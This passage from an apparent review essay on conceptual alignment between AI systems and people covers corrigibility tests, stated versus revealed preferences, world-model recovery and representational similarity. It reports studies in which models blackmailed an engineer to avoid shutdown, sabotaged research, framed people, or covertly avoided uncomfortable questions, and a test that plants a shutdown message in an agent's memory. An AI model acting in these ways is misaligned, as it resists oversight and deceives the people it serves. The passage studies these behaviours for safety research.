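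Wentworth replies that nobody in the example has tried to switch anything off. To do that, the user would clear the conversation or stop the program on the server. She has only typed a sentence about a shutdown, and the chatbot has produced a sentence about not resisting one. The exchange shows what the model writes when asked about a shutdown. We would need a further argument to connect that with what a system containing the model would do during one.

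The gap closes when the text drives the system's behaviour. AutoGPT, an early AI agent, took a goal in ordinary language, wrote itself a plan, and carried out the steps by calling software tools. Even with such an agent, Wentworth thinks its reply to a polite question about shutdown is mostly beside the point. He describes a better test:

1. Give the agent a goal, let it run for a while, then pause it.
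2. Find where it stores summaries of what it has observed, and write there that the user is trying to shut it down.
3. Let it continue, and read the plan it makes.
4. Check that the plan allows the shutdown and that the agent carries out the plan in its usual way.

Wentworth would accept a good result as evidence that this particular agent is corrigible to some degree. The same language model might behave differently inside another system.

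The kitchen robot produces both kinds of text. "The left plate is clean" is a claim. "Put the left plate in the cupboard" is close to an action if a controller carries out whatever the model writes. The controller may still fail to distinguish between verbs, as the action tokenizers did in Li and colleagues' experiment. In some tasks, such as writing a haiku, producing the text is the action, which is why the generation tasks in the potemkin study count as use.

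One reader of Wentworth's post pointed out that people often treat words as evidence, and are usually right to. After meeting a man who introduced himself as John and said he was a chemist, most people would write in their diary that they met a chemist named John. How far to trust a speaker's words depends on how well they have matched the facts before, and for a language model someone has to find that out. The same reader described an experiment on an unnamed model to two Claude models and asked each to predict what that model would do. Only one predicted correctly.

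### What models say they prefer and what they choose

Economists distinguish *stated preferences*, which people report, from *revealed preferences*, which their choices show. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) apply this distinction to language models by comparing the principles a model endorses in general with its decisions in detailed scenarios. For instance, they asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then told the model that it controlled a trolley heading towards five people. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that the trolley scenario is also hypothetical, since the model has no reason to think it really controls a trolley. Wentworth's warning applies to the 2025 experiment because it compares two kinds of text.

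The result of such a comparison also depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 models' stated and revealed rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. Each model's stated ranking came from choosing between two values at a time, and its revealed ranking came from choosing between two courses of action in each of 3,000 written dilemmas. The paper measured agreement with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings match, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one reverses the other.

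When the models had to pick a side every time, ρ varied widely. Mahajan and colleagues then let them answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing values, and excluded those answers from the ranking. Agreement rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the models could also answer "depends" in the dilemmas, agreement fell to around zero or below for many of them, because they gave that answer so often that few choices remained to rank. Such a low score is poor evidence that a model says one thing and does another, because someone who thinks circumstances decide whether truthfulness outweighs privacy has no fixed ranking to depart from.

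Reminding the models of what they had said did not reliably increase agreement. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's stated ranking in its instructions before the dilemmas, agreement often fell, and it fell consistently for the Claude models.

Even a real gap between a model's words and actions may have nothing to do with its concepts. A model that reads someone's private messages may recognise this as a breach of privacy and do it anyway, in which case the problem is its goals. Or it may not classify this as a privacy case. A ranking of values doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

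Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. In one experiment, a model saw two questions, named the one it would answer, and answered it. The models had also labelled questions on 15 features, including how likely the asker was to find an honest answer unwelcome. Questions that a model labelled "high" on this feature scored about 310 points lower on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players, so a model would choose an otherwise similar question over one of these about 86% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy. A user who saw only the model's answers could not detect it, because the model shows the preference by avoiding such questions.

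In the experiment, a model's own label for a question helps to predict whether it will avoid that question, which links a word to an action inside one system. The experiment can't measure a gap between saying and doing, because it didn't ask models which questions they would prefer in the abstract. Labels also varied from model to model, with agreement across all 15 features of 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two models that both avoid "uncomfortable truths" could therefore be avoiding somewhat different questions.

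A model can sometimes describe behaviour of its own that nobody has described to it. In 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions with example answers that always picked the riskier option. The examples didn't use words like "risk", but when the researchers asked the model about its attitude, it described itself as a risk-taker. This is stronger evidence of a common concept than a good definition would be, because the training supplied only choices and the model produced a suitable word for them, much as a robot's description map produces words for a movement.

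### From advice to conduct

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studies the opposite direction, from words to actions. It uses fictional scenarios in which a model acts on its own and can call tools. In an earlier Anthropic study, models in such scenarios sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

A model that used blackmail may still have had the concept of blackmail. One model wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", and then argued that its assigned goal came first. It had applied the word correctly to its own plan, so a better definition would not have helped.

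Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models to behave well almost entirely on conversations without tools. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that this was enough for chatbots but not for agents. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 several kinds of further training and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

| Further training | Average rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
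| None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| About three times as many of those examples | about 1% |
| Conversations advising a user who faces a dilemma | close to zero |

The advice conversations achieved this with 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the large set of examples. The user faces the dilemma in these conversations, and the model only talks about it. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude normally rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

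The advice conversations never showed an AI acting on its own, so whatever they changed in the model must affect both its advice and its actions. They may have changed a concept, such as what counts as undermining someone's oversight. They may instead have changed how much weight the model gives to considerations it already understood, or its character more generally. Some other results favour a change of character. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution, together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work.

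They also considered whether a model might learn to recite the constitution without following it. Their experimental models that recalled the document better also tended to blackmail less, which is evidence against the models only reciting it. But the models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, and this difference persisted in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Training directly on scenarios like those in the tests reduced misconduct on the tests but not on separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did better on an older version of those audits. Someone who looked only at the test scores could have mistaken a narrow habit for a general improvement. Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, cautions in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its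 behaviour only in narrow contexts. So training the kitchen robot to give excellent hygiene advice might change how it handles plates, but its owner should still test what it does with a dirty cloth.

Lindsey also reports that the models now do more of their thinking outside their written reasoning, and that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. The blackmailing model had written that its plan might be blackmail, so a tester could tell a bad goal from a missing concept. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, a tester may have to tell the two apart from its actions or internal activations.

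## Recovering a world model from an agent's actions

A tester with little written reasoning to go on can still watch what a robot chooses but, as with the shiny plate, those choices depend on goals as well as beliefs. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by giving the agent a goal and inferring what it must believe to choose as it does. Inverse reinforcement learning does the reverse, inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour and a known model of its world. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent able to achieve enough different multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, and they give an algorithm that extracts the model from the agent's choices alone.

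### Environment, goals and failure rate

The environment has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. An action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability

P_ss′(a) = P(next state is s′ | state is s, action is a)

These transition probabilities stay the same over time. The agent has at least two actions, can get from any state to any other, and always sees which state it is in. Richens and colleagues define a world model as a set of estimates P̂_ss′(a) close to the true probabilities. The model covers what would follow from an action, but not the current state, which the agent can see.

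In the kitchen, s might be a greasy plate, a might be wiping it, and s′ might be a clean plate. Then P_ss′(a), or p for short, is the chance that one wipe gets a greasy plate clean.

A simple goal is to reach some state or take some action now, at the next step, or eventually. The examiner can combine these sub-goals into ordered sequences and offer several sequences as alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine through a series of steps, or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

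The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it picks an action, given a goal and what has happened so far. For now, the policy involves no randomness. The agent has a *failure rate* of at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves the goal)

If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal half the time, this agent must achieve it at least 40% of the time.

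### Choosing between two incompatible goals

To find p, the examiner tells the robot to do one of two things:

- Turn left, then wipe a greasy plate on 25 occasions, with at most k of the wipes producing a clean plate.
- Turn right, then do the same, with more than k of the wipes producing a clean plate.

The robot can't do both, and its first turn commits it to one of them. It can always find another greasy plate, so its best chance of success depends only on p. The number of successful wipes, X, has a binomial distribution, and the best chances for the two options are P(X ≤ k) and P(X > k). If the robot turns left, we learn that

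P(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(X > k)

With δ = 0, this means the robot's policy treats "at most k" as at least as likely as "more than k". One such answer gives little information about p. If k is 12, for example, a left turn shows only that p is at most 0.5, but the examiner can change k and ask again. Here is what a perfect robot would do if p were exactly 0.5.

| k | P(X ≤ k) | P(X > k) | First turn |
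|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.79 | right |
| 11 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right |
| 12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | either |
| 13 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 14 | 0.79 | 0.21 | left |

Let k* be the smallest k at which the robot turns left. It is close to the expected number of successes, 25p, so the examiner can estimate p as k*/25, which here gives 0.48 or 0.52. The examiner can find k* in five questions by halving the range of k each time. The robot doesn't have to wipe any plates, because only its first turn matters. By repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and outcome, the examiner can recover the whole model.

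### How accurate the estimate is

Each wipe adds two sub-goals, one for wiping a greasy plate and one for the result, and the first turn adds one more. So 25 attempts make a goal of depth 51. Richens and colleagues prove that the error satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. The actual error in the example was 0.02. The bound is loose because it has to hold for every probability, depth and failure rate.

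A less competent agent may choose the less likely option when the two probabilities are close. With δ = 0.5, the robot in the example could switch anywhere from k = 11 to k = 14. The resulting error is at most 0.06, below the formula's bound of 0.14. As long as δ is below 1, greater depth can make the error as small as we like, though halving the bound takes about four times the depth.

The method estimates rare outcomes poorly. If P is 0.01, the error bound at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice the probability. A perfect robot would turn left even at k = 0, so the examiner would record the probability as zero. Richens and colleagues note that agents with limited depth or some failures need not learn such rare transitions. In a kitchen, these could include a 1% chance that a wipe makes someone ill.

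### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is perfect at every goal it can achieve with its next action, but has no guaranteed competence at longer goals. They prove that its choices cannot be used to bound any single transition probability.

Suppose the robot wipes a plate rather than rinsing it when told to get it clean at once. We learn that wiping is at least as likely to work as rinsing, but both might work 1% of the time, or both 99%. If every action has the same effect, every choice is optimal, so such an environment fits whatever the robot does, with any probability of success from 0 to 1. Asking about 25 attempts avoids this problem because the examiner can vary the number of successes and use it as a scale to measure the robot's expectations.

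### The test with 20 states and 5 actions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the algorithm in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents learned how often each transition occurred during a random walk and used those frequencies to plan. The algorithm used only the agents' choices. The table gives the error in the recovered probabilities, averaged over ten agents for each length of walk.

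| Steps of experience | Depth setting 10 | Depth setting 50 | Depth setting 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

More experience reduced the error a great deal, but harder questions hardly helped beyond a depth of about 50. An agent with 500 steps of experience had tried each action in each state only about five times, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agent's limited experience rather than a fault in the algorithm.

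Every agent failed completely at some of the goals, which makes δ equal to 1 and the theorem's bound useless. The algorithm still worked well when agents did well on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) has since proved a version of the theorem that needs only a low average failure rate on the examiner's questions.

These agents had explicit world models from the start, so the experiment shows that the algorithm can recover a model from an agent's choices. The claim that agents trained without an explicit model must acquire one rests on the proof. The proof is about what information the policy contains, and Richens and colleagues don't claim that an agent uses that information to plan.

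Competence also tends to be uneven. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on its current state and goal cannot keep its failure rate under any bound below 1 once goals can be arbitrarily deep. The researchers instead certify transitions one at a time. In a maze with 625 positions, their agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when they put both at certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when they put a pen and paper at uncertified ones. However, certifying a transition requires a good estimate of its true probability from another source, such as a simulator.

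### Recovering what the agent believes

The main theorem recovers facts about the environment, because a competent agent's choices have to fit those facts. Someone who wants to find the robot's mistakes needs the variant that Richens and colleagues describe. It measures success by the agent's own world model M instead of the real world:

P_M(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × max P_M(goal achieved)

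The maximum is over all possible policies. If the agent has a world model M and mostly acts in line with it, the algorithm returns M with the same bound on the error, whether or not M is correct.

The repaired robot uses "clean" to mean "no germs", but it predicts that a cloth removes everything it touches. Suppose it believes that wiping a plate with a dirty cloth has a 90% chance of removing all the germs. It will keep turning right until k reaches 23, so the examiner will estimate its belief as 0.92, even if the true chance is close to zero.

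Behaviour alone can't show whether a robot that makes a poor choice has a wrong belief or planned badly from a correct one, so the examiner has to decide which to assume. Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent does badly in the real world, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour counts as good. Both versions also assume that the robot is trying to achieve the goal it was given. If it has a preference the examiner doesn't know about, such as for turning left, the estimates will be wrong.

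### Comparing two agents

Richens and colleagues don't compare agents with each other. The comparison below is our own extension of their variant, and it is untested.

Put the same questions to two agents, A and B, and estimate the probability each gives to the same transition. If the estimates have errors of at most ε_A and ε_B, then

|P_A − P_B| ≥ |P̂_A − P̂_B| − ε_A − ε_B

At depth 51 with δ = 0, neither error can exceed 0.1, because P(1 − P) is largest when P is 0.5. So if the two estimates differ by more than 0.2, the beliefs must differ too. If the person gives the dirty cloth a 5% chance of removing the germs, she switches at k = 1 and her estimate is 0.04. The robot's estimate is 0.92, so the estimates differ by 0.88 and the beliefs must differ by at least 0.68.

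A small gap between the estimates doesn't rule out a disagreement, since two estimates of 0.5 are compatible with beliefs of 0.4 and 0.6. It only limits how large the disagreement could be. Going to depth 201 would lower the gap needed to establish a disagreement from 0.2 to 0.1.

For the person, each question is in effect a bet on how many of 25 wipes will work. She could easily answer five such questions, but people don't always bet consistently with their beliefs. The examiner wouldn't know her failure rate relative to her own beliefs and would have to allow for it. At δ = 0.5 for both parties, the threshold rises to about 0.28.

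Nayebi proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same set of tests, and neither draws distinctions it doesn't need, they must divide situations in the same way wherever the tests depend on the division. They may encode the division differently, and they need not agree about distinctions the tests don't cover.

### The method assumes shared labels

For each question, the examiner and the agent must already agree on what counts as a greasy plate, a wipe and a clean plate. The algorithm takes the states and the language of goals as given, so it can test the agent's beliefs about the consequences of its actions, but not what the labels mean.

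The original robot uses "clean" to mean "no visible dirt". Asked about wiping with a dirty cloth, it might also give an estimate of 0.92 against the person's 0.04, even though both expect the plate to shine. The same numbers can therefore come from a different belief about cloths or from a different meaning of "clean". Asking whether a laboratory swab changes colour would show which explanation is right, but only if both parties understand that question in the same way.

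### Randomised choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original restrictions. The first is that the agent never randomises. If it does, the examiner has to find out how often it turns each way and look for the k at which left becomes more common than right. This works only if δ is below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin on every question still has at least half the best possible chance of success, and its turns reveal nothing. For N attempts, the bound becomes

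|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)L/N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = ln[2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)]

With 25 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0, this comes to about 0.18 instead of 0.1. A gap between the two agents would have to exceed about 0.35 to count.

The second restriction is that the agent sees the true state. Cifuentes proves that the same bound holds when the agent receives only partial or unreliable observations, which is surprising because the observations could be identical in every state. The bound still holds because the goals have no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all its attempts. Only the first turn requires any knowledge, and the agent may achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has.

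The goals in the proof are still defined in terms of the true states. If the examiner defines them in terms of observations, the method can fail. For example, when every state looks the same, an agent can achieve such goals perfectly without knowing any transition probabilities. A milder form of this problem arises with a robot that can't see germs. Testing it on goals about what its camera shows reveals only what it expects plates to look like, and it may have no way to represent the belief that a goal about germs would test.

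Cifuentes also simplifies the questions. Any of nearly 17 million sequences would meet the goal "at most 12 successes in 25 attempts", but goals with only two sequences are enough, such as "five successes in a row or eight failures in a row".

### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

Richens and colleagues count a list of correct transition probabilities as a world model, even if it contains no general law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Johannes Kepler could predict orbits well by fitting ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force that applied to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues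 wanted to know whether the transformer had learned such a law or could only predict orbits.

Their *inductive bias probe* examines how a model generalises from a little new data:

1. Choose the world model to test for. In Newton's, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make up many small datasets in which the output depends only on that state.
3. Fine-tune the trained model separately on each dataset, and record its outputs for new inputs.
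4. Check whether inputs with similar states get similar outputs across the datasets, and inputs with different states get different ones.

The transformer did poorly, often giving similar outputs for orbits in very different states and different outputs for orbits in similar states. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it to predict gravitational force and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the best-fitting formula was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. Four other samples each gave a different nonsensical formula. A comparison model that received the true state recovered Newton's law every time.

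Models trained on the board game Othello show that an agent may instead keep only the distinctions it needs for its task. They nearly always predicted legal moves, but when researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves correct. Similarly, the robot's "clean" is good enough for shelving plates that somebody has washed properly.

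The orbit model result is consistent with Richens and colleagues' theorem, because the model never had to choose actions to achieve a range of goals, and the theorem guarantees accurate transition probabilities, not a law that explains them. But the result limits what comparing two agents can show. Two agents might give the same probabilities for every transition an examiner asks about and still lack conceptual alignment, because they generalise differently to a new kind of problem.

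In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues represented positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the model began with no information about which positions were close together. Liu's team trained new transformers on numerical coordinates, with noise added so that small errors wouldn't build up. What the models encoded depended on how many past positions they received. With 100, a model's internal activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With 2, they encoded the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well.

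The models that fitted ellipses also made better long-range predictions, so anyone judging by predictive accuracy would have preferred Kepler's model to Newton's. Liu and colleagues identified the difference by looking for weighted sums of activations that matched each quantity. This method shows which quantities the activations encode, but not whether the network uses them to make predictions.

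## Comparing the internal representations of two systems

Liu and colleagues could search their transformers for ellipses and forces because physicists already know which quantities matter in an orbit. Nobody has a list of such quantities for "clean" or "push", and two networks usually represent what they have learned in different ways. Researchers therefore compare how each network relates items to one another. If one network represents a fork as closer to a spoon than to a bowl, they check whether the other does too. *Representational alignment* is the similarity between two systems' patterns of distances among items.

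### Three measures applied to four utensils

Suppose three kitchen robots each turn a photograph of a utensil into a vector of two numbers.

| Utensil | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Spoon | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Ladle | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| Bowl | (−0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, 1) |

The raw numbers are misleading. Robot B's vector for a spoon is identical to robot A's vector for a bowl, but only because each network happened to arrange its code differently during training. A *similarity matrix* avoids this problem by recording how each robot relates its own items to one another:

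K_ij = ⟨f(x_i), f(x_j)⟩

Here f(x_i) is the vector for item i, and the angle brackets mean multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. All the vectors have length 1, so K_ij is the cosine of the angle between the vectors for items i and j. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

| Pair | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork–spoon | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
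| Fork–ladle | 0 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Fork–bowl | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Spoon–ladle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Spoon–bowl | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ladle–bowl | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A and B have the same matrix, so they arrange the utensils identically. Representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, correlates two such columns. Spearman's ρ is 1 for A and B and 0.73 for A and C.

A second measure looks only at which items are close together. Let N_k(i) be the k items most similar to item i. The *nearest-neighbour overlap* of two systems is

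(1/n) Σ_i |N_k^A(i) ∩ N_k^C(i)| / k

With k = 1, A and C score a perfect 1, because both put the fork with the spoon and the ladle with the bowl. With k = 2 they score 0.75. Unrelated systems would score k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.67 here, so 0.75 is hardly better than chance.

The third measure, *Procrustes analysis*, tries to turn one set of vectors until it lies on top of the other. Put each robot's vectors into a matrix with one column per utensil, and find

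D = min_R ‖RA − B‖², subject to RᵀR = I

The condition allows R to rotate or reflect the vectors but not to stretch them. The best R is UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of BAᵀ. A quarter turn takes A exactly onto B, so D = 0. No rotation or reflection improves the fit between A and C, which already agree on the fork and the spoon. The vectors for the ladle and the bowl each differ by a squared distance of 0.4, so D = 0.8. *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, a distance-preserving linear map between two systems' vectors exists if and only if their similarity matrices are identical.

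### The claim that networks are converging

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more tasks had more similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours for a caption overlapped with the vision models' nearest neighbours for the matching image.

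Their theoretical argument concerns what tends to occur together. Some networks learn by telling apart observations that occur close together in time from ones that don't. In an ideal case, the similarity such a network gives to observations a and b approaches

log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

which is high when seeing b makes a more likely. If every event in the world produced exactly one photograph and one caption, photographs would occur together exactly as often as the matching captions, and a vision model and a language model would learn the same similarities. Colour comes close to this ideal. Huh and colleagues recovered roughly the human arrangement of colours from which colours occur together in images, as Abdou's team had from text.

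The argument fails where an observation leaves something out. For example, a photograph of a plate doesn't show the germs on it. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that models can align only to the extent that their inputs share information. They also point out that the highest overlap they found between vision and language was only 0.16, and leave open whether the rest is noise or real disagreement.

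Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?*, used Procrustes analysis to test the idea on individual concepts. For each concept, they averaged a vision model's vectors for many pictures of it and a language model's vectors for its name in many Wikipedia sentences. They fitted the rotation on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest by searching for the correct name among 79,059 candidates. With the best pair of models, the correct name was among the nearest 100 candidates 64% of the time and was the nearest about 5% of the time. To check whether a rotation could match any two sets of vectors, they shuffled one language model's vectors among the words and tried to align them with the originals. The correct word was then among the nearest 100 only 0.1% of the time.

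Li and colleagues tested the rotation on concepts it had not been fitted to, so their result is good evidence of a common structure. A neighbourhood of 100 words corresponds roughly to a broad class of things, though, so the usual success is closer to "some kind of vehicle" than to "ambulance". The vision models that scored highest had also learned from human-supplied category labels. Models trained only to fill in missing parts of images scored lower, but Li and colleagues regard them as the stronger evidence, because their structure could only have come from the images.

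Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, review similar findings for text, images, sounds and brain recordings, and accept that a common structure remains after allowing for standard ways of processing data. They reject the inference that this structure reflects a fundamental level of reality, because it might come from the algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth, where all the data originated. Even a structure specific to Earth would be enough for a person and a robot in the same kitchen to share concepts.

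### Corrections for chance, model size and dataset size

The critics agree that the models have something in common but dispute how much. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons larger models can score as more similar when they aren't. Larger models have vectors with more dimensions, and measures that use the whole similarity matrix give unrelated sets of such vectors a score well above zero. Larger models also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so a high score by chance becomes more likely.

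Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to their images, and recomputes the best score across layers. Repeating this many times gives a threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

max{(s − τ)/(1 − τ), 0}

where s is the original score and 1 is the maximum. For CKA, a measure that compares whole similarity matrices, the correlation between alignment and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours, but not about distances.

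In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), You, Jang and colleagues think this mixes up two differences, since CKA is both global and sensitive to distance. They built a global measure that ignores distance. It connects all the items with the shortest possible set of links and counts how many links two systems share (two of three for robots A and C). This overlap also rose with model ability after the same correction. When they also required the lengths of the shared links to agree, the scores dropped and the trend flattened.

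Agreement about neighbours also depends on the number of candidates. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, note that the original test used 1,024 pairs of images and captions. In a set that small, the nearest neighbours of a car may be the only other vehicles. When the researchers kept k at 10 and added candidates, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 candidates to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models, and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets, so the larger dataset doesn't explain the fall by itself. Given a photograph of a car, the vision model might find cars in the same pose, while the language model finds captions about the same make.

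When Koepke and colleagues instead set k to 1% of the candidates, so that it grew with the dataset, the overlap stayed stable. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1%, so they argue that the local agreement that remained after Gröger's correction was itself coarse. Longer captions improved alignment, but only up to 100 to 250 words. The most recent language models also fell below the trend Huh's team had found, at least when ranked by reasoning benchmarks.

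Gideoni and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the data, so they do not expect larger models to remove it. If "king" is to "queen" as "man" is to "woman", the difference between the first two words' vectors should nearly equal the difference between the last two. Given three terms, every text model they tested ranked the fourth in its top ten more than 75% of the time, while every vision model did so less than 45% of the time. Part of this gap is unsurprising, because many of the analogies involve countries and cities, which are hard to photograph. Linear maps preserve analogies, so none can match the text and vision representations exactly.

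Their other measurement is less convincing. They found that similarities differed 3.3 times as much between a vision model and a text model as between two text models. But by the same measure, the ratio was 10.9 between that vision model and the image half of CLIP, so a high score doesn't require a difference between vision and language.

People show a similar pattern. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared how people judged materials by sight with how they described them in words. The two agreed about broad categories but did not match item by item. Coarse agreement may therefore be about all we should expect between a vision model and a language model. It's little help with the kitchen problem, however, because it only groups plates together, and the task is to tell one shiny plate from another.

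### An agent that learned its words only by acting

These studies compare systems that learned from text and images. In *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) added a system that learned what instructions mean only by carrying them out. They used BabyAI, a simulated grid world of coloured balls, boxes and keys. The agent sees the part of the grid in front of it and can turn left or right, move forward, and pick up, drop or open objects.

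Its instructions combine six verb phrases ("go to", "move towards", "pick up", "escape from", "stay away" and "avoid") with three objects and six colours to make 108 sentences, such as "pick up the blue key". One part of the network turns each sentence into a vector of 128 numbers, and another combines that vector with the image to choose an action. The image-processing part had some earlier training on photographs, but the sentence part started with no knowledge of language.

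Milano and Nolfi trained ten copies of the network on 10,000 recorded episodes to imitate a program that always completes the task. The agents succeeded in about 85% of tasks that involved approaching or picking up an object, and in up to 95% of those that involved moving away from one. The researchers then gave the same 108 sentences to four language models and to the text halves of two vision-language models, CLIP and BLIP, and measured each model's neighbour overlap with the agent.

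| Model compared with the agent | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| LLaMA | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| Qwen | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| BLIP | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| BERT | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| CLIP | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Random vectors | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The abstract gives slightly higher figures for the top four models at k = 15, from 0.70 to 0.73. DeepSeek, LLaMA and Qwen overlapped with one another by 0.83 to 0.93. Milano and Nolfi also shuffled the sentences of one model 1,000 times, and the real overlap was significantly higher than the overlap after shuffling for every model except the random vectors. They conclude that language, vision and action lead to partly shared semantic structures, but caution that similar geometry doesn't establish identical grounding or understanding.

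Procrustes analysis gave a weaker result. On a scale where random vectors score about 1.0 and a perfect match scores 0, the disparity between the agent and DeepSeek, LLaMA or Qwen was about 0.75 to 0.80. For BLIP it was above 0.85, even though BLIP had nearly the same neighbour overlap as the other three.

### How much overlap shared words would produce

An overlap of 0.70 is less impressive than it sounds because the 108 sentences are built from very few parts. Five other sentences differ from "go to the red ball" only in the verb phrase, two only in the object, and five only in the colour. Any system that encodes which words a sentence contains would represent these 12 sentences as similar to "go to the red ball", whether or not it encodes what the words mean.

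The following calculation is our own. Imagine two encoders that understand nothing. Each one counts how many of the three parts two sentences share, gives each part equal weight, and breaks ties at random. Both will put the same 12 sentences among their 15 nearest neighbours. Each fills its remaining three places from the 45 sentences that share exactly one part, and on average 3 × 3/45 = 0.2 of those choices coincide. The expected overlap is

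(12 + 0.2)/15 ≈ 0.81

Counting each word separately, with "go to" as two words, lowers this to about 0.78. For smaller k, each encoder picks k sentences at random from the same 12, so the expected overlap is k/12.

| k | Agent and the top four models | Two encoders that count shared parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04–0.07 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.24–0.25 | 0.42 |
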